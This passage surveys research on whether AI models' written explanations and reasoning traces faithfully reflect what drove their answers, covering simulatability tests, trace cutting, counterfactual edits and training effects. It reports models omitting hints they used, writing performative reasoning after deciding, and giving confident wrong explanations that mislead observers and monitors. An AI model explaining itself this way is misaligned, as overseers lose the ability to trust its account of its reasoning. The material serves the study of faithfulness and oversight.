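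Model-written reasons can also change what people find plausible. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for or against 200 answers to two sets of questions about everyday life. People then rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Arguments in favor raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one set and 0.45 on the other. Arguments against lowered the ratings of correct answers by 1.39 and 1.08 points.

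Even arguments for correct answers lowered those answers' ratings, by 0.26 and 0.44 points. The researchers suggest that people start to doubt something obvious when someone argues for it. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so part of these changes may be due to different raters. But a difference in raters can't explain why arguments for and against the same wrong answers moved ratings in opposite directions. So someone who judges a model by how convincing its reasons are may be measuring how those reasons affect the judge.

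### Predicting answers to new questions

A harder version of the test avoids most of the leakage. The observer reads the model's answer and explanation for one question, then predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation, and calls it forward simulation when the observer predicts the answer being explained.

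Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models wrote their own explanations for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted their answers to 7,000 related cases taken from real data. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

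normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the normalized gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 percentage points it could have risen. The normalized gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about that model.

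But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

Results are less encouraging for behavior that is harder to explain. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied mistakes and unusual behavior on open-ended requests, using two Qwen models. Before training, the models' explanations didn't help observers. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak observers. But because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, they misled strong observers, who apparently took the details seriously.

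### Cutting and editing the trace

Unlike simulatability, which relies on an observer, trace editing intervenes on the model. A tester can stop the trace early and force an answer, which shows whether the model needs the text. The tester can also insert a mistake and let the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes this as a complementary test of whether the text constrains what follows when it is wrong.

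Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut each trace after every token. At each cut they measured the probability of the answer that the model eventually gave, and compared it with the probability after the full trace:

causal importance = average over all cuts of D(probability at the cut, probability after the full trace)

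D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a trace can be cut at four places, and the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.05 at the first three and 1 at the last. The trace's causal importance is then about 0.44, using natural logarithms. If the first three probabilities were 0.5, as they might be on a yes-or-no question, the score would be only 0.16, even though the trace settled the answer. Yu and colleagues therefore preferred tasks with more than two possible answers.

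When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained with an outcome reward on 40 tasks, the causal importance of its written reasoning fell on 19 of them. On 18 it ended below 0.1, meaning the model had largely decided on its answer before it started to write. On tasks where the reasoning ended up having little effect on the answer and being too vague for another model to follow, training without any reasoning worked about as well. Causal importance rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, presumably because the model couldn't do those tasks without writing out the steps.

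Training on a small set of high-quality traces before reinforcement learning substantially raised causal importance. Adding causal importance to the reward also raised it substantially, without reducing accuracy or requiring example traces.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine open-weight reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. The models often settled on an answer internally at a different point from where it appeared in the trace, most often because they kept writing after they had settled. A monitor may mistake these later steps for deliberation. The earlier steps may still have mattered, and *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that in the first experiments of this kind, on Claude models, dependence on the trace varied greatly between tasks.

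Trace editing has several limitations. Cutting text from a trace removes computing time as well as reasons, and either loss could change the answer. DeepSeek V3 did better on equations even when the extra text was just a row of dots. Inserting mistakes avoids this problem, but a model can correct a mistake without writing the correction, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the trace had no effect. Neither method can test an explanation written after the answer. A trace can also determine the answer but leave out the fact that led the model to produce that trace.

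In a related experiment, Pal, Bau and Singh gave five reasoning models reasoning traces written by other models, with any statement of the answer removed (*Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, January 2026). On 100 medical calculations, sharing traces raised the rate at which the models gave the same answer from 25% to 66%. The models also converged on the same wrong answers.

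These traces clearly influence the models that read them. That makes it more plausible that a trace also influenced the model that wrote it, but doesn't prove it, since a justification written after the fact could steer other models just as well. Influence can also increase without accuracy improving. Reinforcement learning on this task raised agreement among models that read one small model's traces from 11% to 39%, while their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

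Fifteen researchers in computing and healthcare also rated traces from four set-ups and tended to prefer those that made models agree more. With only four set-ups, this is weak evidence that the traces people find helpful also help models.

### Changing what the reason names

The most direct test is to change the fact cited in the model's reason. If the baker's broken eggs matter because they leave her with 19, breaking only one should change the answer. Testers can also add a feature to the input and check whether the explanation mentions it if it changed the answer and omits it otherwise.

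*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. A model asked why he stayed might answer "to be helpful". If inserting "secretly" before "stayed" changes the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. If the answer doesn't change, the explanation should leave it out.

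A model's score is the correlation between an inserted word's influence on the answer and whether the model's explanation mentions that word. Suppose 50 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and the model's explanations mention 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50. The correlation is then 0.6. A model that mentioned every inserted word would get no credit.

Two 8-billion-parameter models, from the Llama and Qwen families, started with a near-zero correlation between whether inserted words influenced an answer and whether the explanation mentioned them. The researchers first trained the models on yes-or-no labels to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between their predictions and the truth rose above 0.66, but their explanations still didn't mention the words. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the match between influence and mention raised the correlation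 between the two to 0.664, and to 0.691 on unfamiliar datasets. The improvement carried over poorly from random words to a user's stated opinion. Evidently a model can have information about what influenced its answer but leave it out of its explanation until training rewards including it.

Lee and colleagues applied the same idea to images. GPT-5 turned each reason into an instruction to weaken the evidence it cited, and an image editor made the change. If the model relied on that evidence, its confidence in its original answer should have dropped. Confidence dropped in 75.1% of cases for the untrained models, 59.2% after answer-only reinforcement learning and 65.7% after training on written reasons. Training on reasons had raised agreement by 9 points, but it lowered this measure by about 9 points compared with the untrained models.

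Random and irrelevant edits lowered confidence in 46% and 49% of cases, so the cited evidence had some influence. The decline was also uneven across models. LLaVA's rate fell from 79.5% to 57.2%, while Gemma's rose from 63.4% to 69.3%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the larger models cited many details, some unimportant, and that the smaller models learned to do the same. The measure is rough, because it counts any drop in confidence, however small, and people judged only about three quarters of the edits successful.

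Changing an input to see whether the answer changes can miss a true reason when another reason is enough to produce the same answer. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant for low income and unpaid debts, either of which would be enough. Raising the income won't change the decision, even though income was one of the reasons. A change can also affect more than the tester intended, and each test covers only the features that someone thought to change.

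Reasoning models have had some of their worst results on tests of this kind. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites work in which models trained with reinforcement learning acknowledged using a hint in the prompt less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* cites another study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. Both findings can hold, because a reasoning model can be much more faithful than an ordinary one and still usually fail to mention the hint.

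Explanations can be both human-like and faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change. The share of edits that succeeded rose 12 points with each doubling of model size, and larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words people had highlighted. But size may have improved both, so the result doesn't show that training a model on people's highlights would make its explanations more faithful.

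### What training on human explanations changes

There is little direct evidence on this question. Hase and colleagues trained T5 on human explanations, but T5 is far weaker than current models, and their measure, simulatability, can't establish what caused an answer. In the more recent training studies, models or programs supplied the explanations, or researchers rewarded the model's own. Yu and colleagues tested whether imitating good traces helps, but not whether human traces help more than others.

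*Shape of Thought* (2025) compared human-written traces with model-written ones in models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Training on model-written traces often produced higher accuracy, even when all of those traces ended in wrong answers. One reason the researchers give is that model-written traces are closer to what the trained model would write itself. A model may also rely less on text that is unlike its own, but the study did not measure reliance.

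A developer could test whether the stated reasons drive the answer by training one copy of a model on labels, a second on labels with human explanations, and a third on the same explanations swapped between examples. All three would then explain their answers to new questions, and the developer would change the facts they cite to see whether the answers change. The label-only copy may need a few examples in its prompt, because in Lee and colleagues' study, one model trained only on labels failed to write the requested reasons 86% of the time.

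The developer should add a second test, such as cutting the trace, because Dhaini and colleagues found that different measures of faithfulness can give substantially different results for the same explanations. Comparing the copies on questions where all three gave the same answer would also help. Otherwise, a copy that is merely more accurate could look more faithful, because its answers would change correctly whenever the facts did.
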